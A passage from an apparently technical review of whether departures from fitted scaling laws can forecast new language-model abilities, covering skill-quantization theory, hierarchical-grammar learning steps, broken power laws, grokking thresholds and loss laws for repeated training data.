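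The forecast by Nam and colleagues used the frequency of each task and did not need a departure. Michaud and colleagues suggest a similar method for language models, which is to estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text and use that to work out when a model should learn it. This would be a better warning than a residual if it worked, but it also requires knowing the threshold, which may differ between skills. The five tasks that Nam and colleagues used had similar thresholds by design and could not interact.

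### The size of the signal

A skill that lowers the loss by 1 nat on 0.1% of tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.001 nats. With seed noise of 0.003, as in the earlier worked example, the average of n runs has a standard error of 0.003/√n. The fall equals two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.003 / 0.001)² = 36

Even with 36 runs, the measured fall would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. It would take about 73 runs for the measured fall to be at least two standard errors 80% of the time. Both figures assume that the fitted curve is exact. If the experimenter also has to fit the curve and its floor, as in the worked example, measuring a fall of two standard errors would take about 210 runs at each of five dataset sizes, or more than 1,000 in total.

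The example also assumes an unusually large effect. A pattern that affects 0.1% of tokens occurs 16 million times in a dataset of 16 billion. If 1,000 occurrences were enough to learn it, the model would have done so within the first million tokens. The patterns it is just learning at 16 billion tokens would each lower the average loss by only about 0.00000006 nats. A skill that affects 0.1% of tokens and is still unlearned at that point must be unusually hard.

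Measuring the loss only on the affected tokens stops the other 99.9% from diluting the signal. Seed noise is larger on a small subset, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.1 nats, about 33 times the noise in the average loss.

| Tokens measured | How much of the skill the model has learned | Fall in loss | Seed noise | Runs for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All of it | 0.001 | 0.003 | 36 |
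| All | One fifth | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 900 |
| Affected only | All of it | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Affected only | One fifth | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The test set must be large enough to include tokens that depend on the skill. If the skill affects one token in 1,000, the 10 million tokens that Michaud and colleagues used for Pythia would include 10,000 affected tokens. If the loss on those tokens has a standard deviation of about 2 nats, their average loss would have a standard error of only 0.02 nats.

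A single run could therefore detect a partly formed skill, which in this account is the best chance of advance warning. But the experimenter has to know which tokens to measure before any model has learned the skill. That is possible for a task named in advance, though not for abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

### Departures without a new ability

Other theories predict departures that have nothing to do with an approaching ability. In the coverage model of *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, the list of patterns is finite, and the remaining loss falls faster than a power law as the model nears the end of the list. The loss drops below the curve because little is left to learn, but the conjecture would infer the opposite. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, find that a limited range of structure in the data makes performance level off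 instead, which would put the loss above an extrapolated curve.

A change in what limits the model has a similar effect. Zou and colleagues assume that the loss depends only on the scarcest resource. A model of fixed size would then follow the data curve until it ran out of capacity, and stop improving. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it predicts a gradual flattening. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the arguments for each resource alone do not determine how the two combine, so theory cannot settle whether the curve flattens abruptly or gradually.

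*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies a linear model in which rare features that never occur in the training data often dominate the loss. The loss peaks where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training examples. Adding data to a model of fixed size could take it through this peak, producing a positive departure and then a rapid improvement without the model acquiring any particular skill. This is less likely in large language models trained for one pass, which do not fit their training text exactly.

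A departure can also be gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation theory, the mathematics of randomly connected clusters, to explain why data might contain tasks with power-law frequencies. In Brill's model, each cluster of related examples is a task, and the network must both encounter the task and learn a smooth function within it. The loss is therefore a combination of two power laws. If their exponents are 0.5 and 0.6, the slope of the combined curve rises from 0.474 at a million examples to 0.488 at a billion. A single power law fitted to the smaller datasets would leave increasingly negative residuals at larger sizes, even without an abrupt change at any particular size. Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters, so it is unknown whether language has this structure.

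### Skills built from parts

The best argument for advance warning assumes that skills are not independent. Adding long numbers, for example, requires adding single digits, carrying, and matching up the columns. Text also contains many single-digit sums, so a model that learns to add single digits predicts those sums better, which lowers its loss even if it still gets every long sum wrong.

Suppose that a model learns the three parts at 2, 5 and 10 billion tokens. Its score on long sums stays near zero until 10 billion, but the loss on the relevant tokens falls at 2 billion and again at 5 billion. The score therefore rises at five times the data of the first fall and twice the data of the second. Each fall coincides with a gain in one part, but the forecast is of the score on long sums, which requires all three.

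The parts of a task can also improve smoothly. If the task needs all of them, performance on it then improves late and steeply, as does a score that requires every token of an answer to be correct. Nam and colleagues cite experiments by Okawa and colleagues on diffusion models, in which steadily improving parts combined in this way into an ability that appeared suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a network of dependencies between quanta might be more realistic than their list of independent quanta. They also note that a task will improve sharply if the quanta it needs are close together in the learning order. The model then learns those quanta at nearly the same time, so the lead is short.

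The argument is a weak basis for forecasting for two reasons. First, a part such as adding digits is useful for many skills, so a forecaster who sees that a model has learned it can't tell which of those skills will come next, or whether the data contains enough examples of the remaining parts. Second, a part that affects few tokens is as hard to detect in the average loss as any other skill that affects few tokens. A forecaster would have to know the parts beforehand and measure each one separately, which is the idea behind measured precursors.

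### Steps in hierarchical data

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, the clearest theoretical case of parts being learned before the whole. The model generates artificial sentences from a tree. In the simplest version, a symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each symbol in that pair expands into another pair, and so on down to the visible tokens. Every symbol has m possible expansions, and no pair can come from two different symbols.

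Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, worked out how many sentences a model needs to predict the last token. Neighboring tokens come from the same symbol one level up, so they are strongly correlated. Tokens farther apart are related only through symbols higher in the tree, and their correlations are weaker. A finite dataset adds sampling noise to every correlation, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sentences. The model can use only the correlations that exceed the noise, so it learns the lowest level first. With v symbols at each level, it can learn level ℓ once the dataset has about

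P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v)

sentences. The table gives the predictions for one of the grammars they tested, with v = 32, m = 8 and three levels. The losses are upper bounds.

| Highest level learned | Sentences needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 341 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 21,800 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 0.54 |

Transformers trained on this data had steps in their loss at approximately the predicted dataset sizes. These steps are hundreds of times larger than the seed noise in the earlier example. Someone who had seen only the steps for the two lower levels, which were a factor of 64 apart in dataset size, could have correctly predicted the step for the third. The same reasoning would also predict a fourth step at about 90 million sentences, which would not occur because the tree has only three levels.

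Cagnetta and Wyart altered parts of the sentences and checked whether the internal representations of a second type of network changed. The networks began to represent each hidden level at the same dataset sizes at which the loss dropped, so within a level there was no sign that the drop came first.

In a deep enough tree, the steps also combine into an approximate power law, with an exponent of one third for this grammar. The theory therefore explains both sudden gains and a regular scaling law with the same mechanism. The quantization model does too, but in this theory the skills depend on one another.

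### From artificial grammars to real text

The assumptions that produce the steps do not hold for real text. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that in real text, sentence trees vary in shape, rules are not equally likely, and the same phrase can have several interpretations. When they trained models on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, the loss fell smoothly. It leveled off at a dataset size that depended on how much preceding text the model could use, as they had predicted from the correlations between characters.

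In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) have since extended the theory to rules that occur with unequal frequency. They found that, for next-token prediction, rule frequencies affect the local details of the loss curve but not its overall exponent. A local departure could therefore reflect how common certain constructions are, without changing how fast loss falls with more data in the long run.

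Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) come closest to matching real language in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They assume that a dataset of a given size lets a model use context only up to a certain distance, and that the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance. The data exponent then depends on how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. From measurements of these two rates, they predicted exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed, within the estimated errors, with the losses of models trained from scratch on different amounts of data.

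In this theory, each context length has its own data threshold, but the thresholds are so close together that no steps appear. On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data. Once rescaled for context length, the loss curves for different lengths fell approximately on a single smooth curve. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a similar progression within one training run, in which a language model with about 165 million parameters generated text that stayed coherent over longer spans as training went on.

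A departure could still occur if the rate at which correlations between tokens weaken changes with distance. In WikiText, this rate changes at about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the rate for shorter distances because their datasets were too small to make longer contexts useful. If the theory holds at larger scales, the slope of the loss curve may change once models can use more than about 32 tokens of context, and a forecaster could use the text alone to estimate when. But the theory covers average loss and can't be used to predict which tasks, if any, would improve at that point.

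## Controlled experiments on dataset size

In the closest published test of the conjecture, networks learned to add four-digit numbers. Their performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but the researchers could predict the improvement only once they had results from training on at least 720 examples. Other small experiments have found critical dataset sizes, below which a network memorizes its examples and above which it learns a general rule. Some measurable quantities change below the critical size, but using them as a warning usually requires knowing what the network is about to learn.

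### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on 144 to 1,008 addition problems. At each dataset size they averaged the results of more than 1,000 transformers with different random starts, which reduces the noise from those starts by a factor of more than 30. They fitted their broken power law to the results for the smaller datasets and compared its predictions with the results for the larger ones.

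The fitted curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples, after which it was much steeper. The predictions were accurate only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. The lead, measured as the ratio of these two dataset sizes, is therefore 415/720, or 0.58. A ratio below one means that the forecast came after the gain had started.

A forecast made at 720 examples could still help someone who wanted to know how much performance would improve rather than when it would start improving. But the largest dataset had only 1,008 examples, so the experiment tested such forecasts on at most 1.4 times as much data.

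The experiment was also an incomplete test of the conjecture because the networks only did addition. The departure and the capability gain therefore come from the same curve, rather than from an average loss and a separate task, so the experiment tested only whether the early part of the curve predicts the later part. Every training step also used the whole dataset, so networks with more examples used more compute per step.

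### The precision a forecast would need

Caballero and colleagues next asked whether even more runs would have allowed an earlier forecast. They treated the fitted addition curve as the true curve, generated exact points from it, and refitted the formula to the points at smaller dataset sizes. This is equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs, provided the formula is exactly right. Extrapolation still failed unless the points reached at least 415 examples. Even under these ideal conditions, the lead was about one, which means the forecast gave no advance warning.

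The formula shows why. At a dataset size D well below the break, the loss above the floor is lower than the first power law predicts by a fraction of approximately

c1 f1 (D/d1)^(1/f1)

where d1 is the size at the break, c1 is the change in slope and f1 sets how gradual the bend is. The table uses an invented break that adds 3 to the slope. It gives the size of the departure and the number of runs needed for it to equal two standard errors, assuming that seed noise is 10% of the loss above the floor and that the first power law is known exactly.

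| Dataset size relative to the break | Gradual break (f1 = 0.2) | Sharper break (f1 = 0.1) | Very sharp break (f1 = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8%, 120 runs | 0.03%, 470,000 runs | 0.00001%, 2 trillion runs |
| 80% | 16%, 2 runs | 3%, 44 runs | 0.2%, 14,000 runs |
| 100% | 34%, 1 run | 19%, 1 run | 10%, 4 runs |

With 1,000 runs at each size, an experimenter could easily detect the 3% departure at 80% of the dataset size where the break occurs, which is a lead of 1.25. Caballero and colleagues tested whether they could extrapolate the whole curve, which is harder than noticing that the loss has started to depart from the first power law, so their result doesn't rule out a short warning before the break.

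Such a warning would be of little use for predicting what comes next. Well before the break, the departure depends only on its exponent, 1/f1, and its overall height, and these two quantities can't determine the three constants. With f1 at 0.1, for example, a break at 415 examples that adds 3 to the slope looks almost the same in advance as a break at 370 that adds 0.95. At 207 examples the two curves differ by about three parts in ten million, and telling them apart would take roughly 400 billion runs. Yet at 830 examples, the loss above the floor is 13% of what the original power law predicts with the first break, and 46% with the second.

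In exact arithmetic, enough noiseless points would determine all the constants, no matter how early the points stopped. The simulated fit presumably failed below 415 because the fitting routine has limited numerical precision. Real measurements would be far less precise than the routine's arithmetic.

### Extrapolation on other tasks

The 75% success rate that Caballero and colleagues reported for the broken power law on language tasks comes from 20 curves plotted against the amount of training data: ten of BIG-Bench scores, five of language-modeling losses and five of translation losses. None of the four simpler formulas was best on more than 10% of the curves.

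Nearly all the fits behind these successes included points around a break, so they do not show that anyone can foresee one. Caballero and colleagues also report cases in which the earlier points plus a single point beyond the last break were enough for an accurate extrapolation. The formula thus predicts a curve well once its slope has begun to change, which is useful for planning but is different from the conjecture. Caballero and colleagues also count any curve with at least one break as emergent, so predicting an "emergent" task in their sense need not mean predicting an abrupt gain.

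Win counts don't show how small some of the differences were. On the five language-modeling losses, the ordinary power law with a floor already had typical errors of 0.03% to 0.17%, which left very little departure for a break to explain.

A later comparison also casts doubt on the size of the advantage. Lee and colleagues, who developed the Bayesian method based on artificial curves, refitted all five formulas to the same 20 language curves. Their average errors match the original ones almost exactly for the simpler formulas but are about twice the original ones for the broken law. They also tested 192 curves from Choshen and colleagues' collection of published language models.

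| Curves | Broken law, original fit | Broken law, refitted | Best simpler formula, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sets of BIG-Bench scores | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 5 language-modeling losses | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| 5 translation losses | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 192 published language-model curves | Not tested | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The refitted broken law was the least accurate of the five formulas on the BIG-Bench scores and the published language models, most likely because its extra constants are hard to estimate. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the researcher fits them and chooses the number of breaks. It was still clearly the best of the five on curves that rise before falling again, which the simpler formulas cannot represent.

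Breaks may be somewhat useful in forecasting. When Lee and colleagues added curves with breaks to the artificial data used to train their forecasting network, its error fell from 3.2% to 2.7% on the published language models but stayed at 1.5% on their other language curves.

### Dataset sizes at which networks generalize

Abrupt improvement with more data is common in arithmetic tasks. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) reports that when networks with 10.6 million parameters were trained on addition, their accuracy could rise from 0% to 100% over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. Networks trained on ordinary notation never reached 100%, but they could reach it when the digits of the answer were reversed so that they could start with the units. Spelling out the intermediate steps reduced the number of examples needed. The critical dataset size therefore depends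 on how the data is written as well as on the task.

One proposed explanation for the jump in addition accuracy is based on matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table when only some entries are known. Every row of an addition table is the first row plus a constant. If too few entries are known, many tables with a similarly simple structure fit them, but with enough entries only the correct one does. The structure of the task can therefore be used to estimate roughly where the jump will occur, without measuring any departure from a fitted scaling law. The explanation is incomplete because the networks could also add numbers that were missing from the training data, and matrix completion cannot fill in a row that has no known entries.

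Dataset size also matters in grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to two competing mechanisms inside the network, one that memorizes and one that computes the underlying rule. Weight decay favors the mechanism that can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Each additional example increases the parameter size needed for memorization but not for computing the rule. At the critical dataset size, both mechanisms need equally large parameters. Above that size, continued training eventually replaces memorization with the rule.

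To test this, they used addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. They measured how efficiently networks memorized by training some on random answers, where there was no rule to find. They measured how efficiently networks used the rule in others that had learned it from large datasets. As expected, memorizing became less efficient as the dataset grew, while using the rule did not.

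This is the clearest case of a measurable quantity changing below the critical dataset size. Memorizing more data requires larger parameters, and a forecaster could extrapolate this increase to the point where memorizing requires parameters as large as those needed for the rule. But the size needed for the rule is known only because other networks had already learned it, so the method would not work for an ability that no model has yet acquired. Both sizes also varied considerably between random starts. The method measures the size of the parameters, so it does not show that the loss departs from a fitted curve.

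Test accuracy was a much weaker warning sign. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule and continued training them on smaller datasets. The networks lost the rule if the new dataset was too small. Final accuracy dropped from high to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. They found the same pattern on other tasks.

Near the critical size, the results depended on chance and on training time. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. Of the 200 networks, at least six ended with partial accuracy, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes over the data before they generalized fully. The time needed to generalize increases faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. Someone who stops training too soon will therefore overestimate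 the critical size and could record a false alarm for a network that only needed more time.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, studied the same addition task and defined the critical size as the smallest dataset with which a network reaches a target accuracy. With about 2,000 examples, their networks memorized the data within 500 steps and generalized after about 3,500. With 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50%, although Varma and colleagues considered that number somewhat above the critical size. The two groups define critical size differently, but the shorter training used by Zhu, Fu and colleagues probably also explains part of the disagreement.

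Zhu and colleagues found that, below the critical dataset size, the time a model took to memorize its training examples hardly changed with the amount of data. Progress on those examples therefore did not show that a slightly larger dataset would lead the model to learn a general rule.

### When the data is real text

Zhu and colleagues also trained one-layer networks to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. With a large enough dataset, accuracy on new reviews stayed near the 50% expected from guessing for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%. Across dataset sizes, however, final accuracy rose gradually, from about 67% below the critical size to about 80% with more data. An experimenter would have seen progress before the threshold by testing accuracy on the task directly, without fitting a curve.

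On Yelp reviews, the threshold mattered even less. The full training set had about 350,000 reviews, and using 10% of them reduced accuracy by only about 5%. In a third test, on questions about medical research, the networks generalized faster as the dataset grew, but training was less stable.

Delayed generalization, or grokking, appeared in the review experiments partly because Zhu and colleagues set out to produce it. They multiplied the initial parameters by ten and used weak weight decay, which slows the change from memorizing to generalizing. They suggest that grokking might also occur in large language models but be hidden by faster learning, though this is a guess because they did not test large models.

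The inconsistent effect of model size also makes these thresholds harder to apply elsewhere. In Zhu and colleagues' IMDB experiments, larger networks needed more data to generalize. They acknowledge that this conflicts with ordinary scaling laws and suggest that their simplified training setup may be responsible. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports the opposite for modular addition, where larger networks generalized from fewer examples.

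The training method can also change the amount of data needed for grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes grokking below the usual critical dataset size when a network learns from another that has already grokked. A forecast based only on the amount of data would miss this effect.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a measurement improves on what is already known. It compares how long networks take to memorize and to generalize, and uses the model size at which the two times are equal to predict the smallest model that will grok. Its predictions were better than those based on the task and the share of data used for training (p = 0.037). However, only 14 of 25 combinations had both a predicted and an observed size, and few of these were at the larger shares of data. The predictions were also of model size, so they do not directly support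 forecasts from dataset size.

In some simplified models, theory can replace these measurements. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), researchers can calculate when delayed generalization will occur if they know the number of examples, the geometry of the problem and the strength of regularization (weight decay and other methods of discouraging overfitting). No comparable calculation exists for a particular ability in a large language model.

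### How far toy tasks carry over

Varma and colleagues expect their basic ideas to apply to realistic models, but not necessarily the sharp threshold. On modular addition, a model can either memorize answers, which is quick to learn but inefficient, or use a rule that is efficient but slow to learn, with nothing in between. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the mechanisms involved probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly a model learns them. The gradual changes on film reviews are consistent with this.

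The networks in the grokking experiments were also trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. A language model trained on most of its text only once has much less chance to memorize it before learning a rule. The critical dataset sizes are therefore more relevant to training with many repetitions than to the single pass that the standard scaling law assumes.

The addition experiment is informative mainly as a negative result, because extrapolation gave no advance warning of a sharp break. The experiment had a single known task, more than 1,000 runs at each size and a formula that fitted the results well. These conditions are far more favorable than any a developer of large language models could arrange, so extrapolating a large model's average loss is unlikely to give advance warning either.

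Gradual breaks are more promising. In the invented example with f1 at 0.2, the loss above the floor is already 1.8% below the first power law at half the data. But if the task accounted for only a thousandth of a language model's loss above the floor, the total would depart from its power law by about 0.002%.

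## Training on repeated data

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text several times. The loss then usually ends up above the single-pass curve, and the size of the gap is a fair estimate of how much fresh text would lower the loss. The conjecture therefore comes closest to being true when data is repeated. But the estimate covers only average loss, it changes with the training recipe, and a developer can calculate most of it without measuring a departure.

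### The supply of text

The evidence that leading developers are short of fresh text is mostly indirect. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, state that developers have exhausted the high-quality public text used for the largest models, but they rely on earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, make the narrower claim that general web text is relatively easy to scale up, while high-quality text on particular subjects is much harder.

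Figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 fit the narrower claim. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists the model at 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. The corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives it a size term of 0.044 and a data term of 0.031, so doubling its parameters would have helped slightly more than doubling its text. However, the model dates from 2024, and its total token count doesn't show whether the text included enough mathematics or medicine.

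Li and colleagues did part of their work at ByteDance, and Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) did most of the work for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* at Apple. Both groups studied how often to repeat scarce text, which suggests that the shortage of specialized text is a practical problem for companies that train models.

### Why repetition raises the loss

A model can learn patterns on a second pass through its training text that it missed on the first. It learns less from later passes, because the text contains no new examples, and it begins to memorize details of particular sentences that don't help it predict other text. This is called overfitting, and it shows up as a loss that keeps falling on the training text but levels off or rises on new text.

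The single-pass law of Hoffmann and colleagues includes neither effect. Using the total number of tokens processed as its input means treating every repeat as fresh text, which makes the predicted loss too low.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, separate two comparisons that earlier studies had mixed up. Extra passes usually improve on a single pass over the same text, at least for the first few, but they usually do worse than a single pass over the same number of fresh tokens. The second difference is the fresh-data gap. In their experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. After eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 65% of a fresh one if the model had processed 300 tokens per parameter, and nothing if it had processed only five tokens per parameter.

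### Laws for repeated data

In the formulas below, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The model processes U(1 + R) tokens in total.

Muennighoff and colleagues published an influential correction in 2023. It replaces the total with a smaller, effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The constant R* controls how quickly repeated data loses its value. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to their own runs and got an R* of 7.75. At that value, eight passes over a dataset count as one pass over 5.6 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes can count as more than 8.75 times as much.

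Because D_eff never falls, the formula cannot predict that further passes will raise the loss. But where Chai and Xiong could compare a repeated run with a single pass over the same text, the repeated run ended with a higher loss about a quarter of the time.

Muennighoff and colleagues also included a correction for models that are large relative to their training text. Lovelace and colleagues found that this correction mostly compensated for errors in the single-pass law, which had been fitted to data from Hoffmann and colleagues. That law explained only 71% of the variance in Lovelace and colleagues' 29 single-pass runs. A law fitted to those runs explained 99%, and using it made the correction negligible. The advice on how to spend extra compute also reversed, from smaller models with more passes to larger models with fewer.

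Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty for overfitting to the single-pass law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P R^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms count repeated text as if it were new. The fourth grows with model size and the number of passes, and shrinks as unique text increases. In the main experiments δ was 1.68, so each extra pass did more damage than the one before. The formula also fitted the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the 2023 formula did, but there δ was only 1.04. A simpler version, with the penalty P R N/U, has a single constant to fit.

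The SoftQ law in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* predicts the lowest loss attainable from a given amount of unique text, after a search for the best number of passes, learning rate and weight decay:

L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

SoftQ has no overfitting term, because the search chooses settings that avoid the worst overfitting. The constant ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor changes from model size to the amount of text. Under SoftQ, extra text helps larger models more, as the experiments showed, whereas the standard law gives the same benefit at every model size. For an extremely large model, the fit reduces to L = 0.306 + 2.249 U^(−0.125), where U is the amount of unique text in billions of tokens. The floor of 0.306 is far below the 1.82 in the corrected law for single-pass training, but the runs barely constrain it because their amounts of unique text differed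 by only a factor of four.

Chai and Xiong measured the fresh-data gap directly, by training models on fresh text at every size and budget. They report loss in bits per byte of text. One bit per byte is about 2.8 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. The gap followed

gap = 0.0203 z^1.07, where z = R N/U

so it depends on the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter.

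The table compares the errors of the three newer laws with the error of the 2023 formula on the same runs.

| Law | Range of runs | Error of the new law | Error of the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, up to 16 passes | 0.6% of variance in repeated runs unexplained | 42% unexplained |
| SoftQ | 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 100 to 400 million unique tokens, tuned number of passes | 0.008 nats | 0.023 nats |
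| Chai and Xiong | 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, up to 16 passes | 3% of the loss | 13% of the loss |

When fitted to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens, SoftQ also predicted the losses of held-out runs with 400 million, with an error of 0.006 nats compared with 0.033 nats for the 2023 formula.

The 3% error in the last row comes from a law for the whole loss and is too large for measuring the effect of moderate repetition. At a loss of 1 bit per byte, the error is 0.03 bits per byte, while the gap for four passes at 20 training tokens per parameter is about 0.01. This is a good reason to compare repeated runs with real runs on fresh text when it is available.

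The newer laws and measurements both indicate that a fixed supply of text limits how much training is useful. In separate runs on 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 on web text.

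### What fresh text would save

The fit by Lovelace and colleagues can be used to work out an example. Suppose a model with 250 million parameters makes eight passes over 200 million tokens, with the standard weight decay of 0.1. It processes 1.6 billion tokens. If they were all fresh, the predicted loss would be

1.8383 + 0.6563 + 0.5781 = 3.0727

The repetition penalty raises the predicted loss by 0.135 nats, to 3.208. Replacing the repeats with fresh text would remove this penalty, which is 45 times the seed noise of 0.003 assumed in the earlier worked example. In the next table, the model and the total number of tokens stay the same and only the amount of unique text varies.

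| Unique tokens | Passes | Penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 16 | 0.875 | 3.947 |
| 200 million | 8 | 0.135 | 3.208 |
| 400 million | 4 | 0.018 | 3.091 |
| 800 million | 2 | 0.002 | 3.074 |
| 1.6 billion | 1 | 0 | 3.073 |

Doubling the unique text to 400 million tokens would bring 87% of the reduction in predicted loss, and going beyond 800 million would add almost nothing unless the model also trained for longer. One pass over 3.2 billion tokens would lower the predicted loss by a further 0.148, but the ordinary single-pass law forecasts that gain without any departure from the law.

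Lovelace and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the penalty at 0.014, but they held the single-pass law fixed, so this excludes any error in the baseline. The choice of formula matters more. For this example, their one-constant penalty gives a gap of 0.20 and the 2023 formula gives 0.09 when both are fitted to the same runs.

A developer with no new text can't measure the gap directly but could train on half the available text for twice as many passes. In this example, the loss would rise by 0.74, which would be strong evidence that the model is short of text.

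The most favorable reading of the conjecture therefore holds for loss, but the measured departure adds little to the forecast. If a repetition law exists for a similar setup, anyone who knows N, U and R can calculate the penalty before training. Under the testable form of the claim, the penalty is then part of the fitted curve, not a departure from it. Only a difference between the measured loss and the repetition law's prediction would add information, and nobody has shown that such differences forecast anything.

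### From loss to tasks

The fresh-data gap is an average over all tokens, so it can't show which abilities the missing text would improve. Chai and Xiong measured only loss and left tests of ability to future work.

Lovelace and colleagues tested their models on 19 language tasks, using the average loss on the text of the tasks. In one comparison with 500 million unique tokens, a model with 950 million parameters had a loss 0.055 nats lower than a model with 700 million, but did slightly worse on the tasks. They also compared two weight-decay settings at five budgets, and at two of those budgets the setting with the lower general loss did worse on the tasks. But whenever two models trained on the same budget differed by more than 0.08 nats in general loss, the one with the lower loss also did better on the tasks. A gap of 0.135 nats would therefore probably bring some improvement on average,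 though this can't be used to predict the change on any single task.

Results on individual tasks are much less even. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tests a method that also trains the model on text with some words hidden. The method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. According to the study, at somewhat larger data budgets the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model went from below chance to a little above it. Accuracy on science questions rose by 2 percentage points. On the other five tasks with an accuracy score, the change was less than 1 point, and two of the scores fell slightly. The average loss gave no way to predict that BoolQ would change most.

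Additional text may also contain too little of the subject a developer wants the model to learn. Li and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn a knowledge-dense subject only if that subject's share of the training text exceeds a threshold. If so, a developer could close the fresh-data gap with a large amount of general text and still see no improvement in that subject.

### Regularization

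The gap also depends on how strongly the training recipe discourages overfitting. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the coefficient of their one-constant penalty fell by about 70%. The table applies their full law for each setting to the same example, eight passes over 200 million tokens.

| | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 1.6 billion fresh tokens | 3.073 | 3.160 |
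| Repetition penalty | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| Loss after eight passes | 3.208 | 3.199 |

The two recipes reach almost the same loss on repeated text, but the gap between repeated and fresh text is more than three times as large for the first. Most of the difference arises because strong weight decay makes the model worse at learning from fresh text. A developer who obtained the fresh text would choose the weaker setting and reach a loss of 3.073, so the fresh text would lower the loss by about 0.13 from either starting point. Someone who used strong weight decay for both runs would estimate the reduction at 0.04.

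Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. At z = 1, their gap converts to about 0.056 nats per token at four bytes per token, while the one-constant penalties of Lovelace and colleagues are 0.023 with weak weight decay and 0.007 with strong. We would expect this order if weight decay explained the differences, but the two groups also used different optimizers and datasets.

### Mixture and order

Developers often repeat only the scarce part of their text and fill the rest of the training data with fresh text. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, for example limited German text with unlimited English. The best number of repeats for the German text reached 15 to 20, while a common guideline for repeating a whole dataset is about four. They attribute the difference to the fresh text, which limits overfitting. A law fitted to runs that repeat everything would therefore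 predict too large a penalty for a mixture.

The results also show that a developer can create a data shortage by filtering strictly. Training with the top 1% of a web collection, ranked by quality, meant repeating 26 million tokens many times. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the top 10%. The developer could have avoided much of the damage by relaxing the filter, without collecting any new text.

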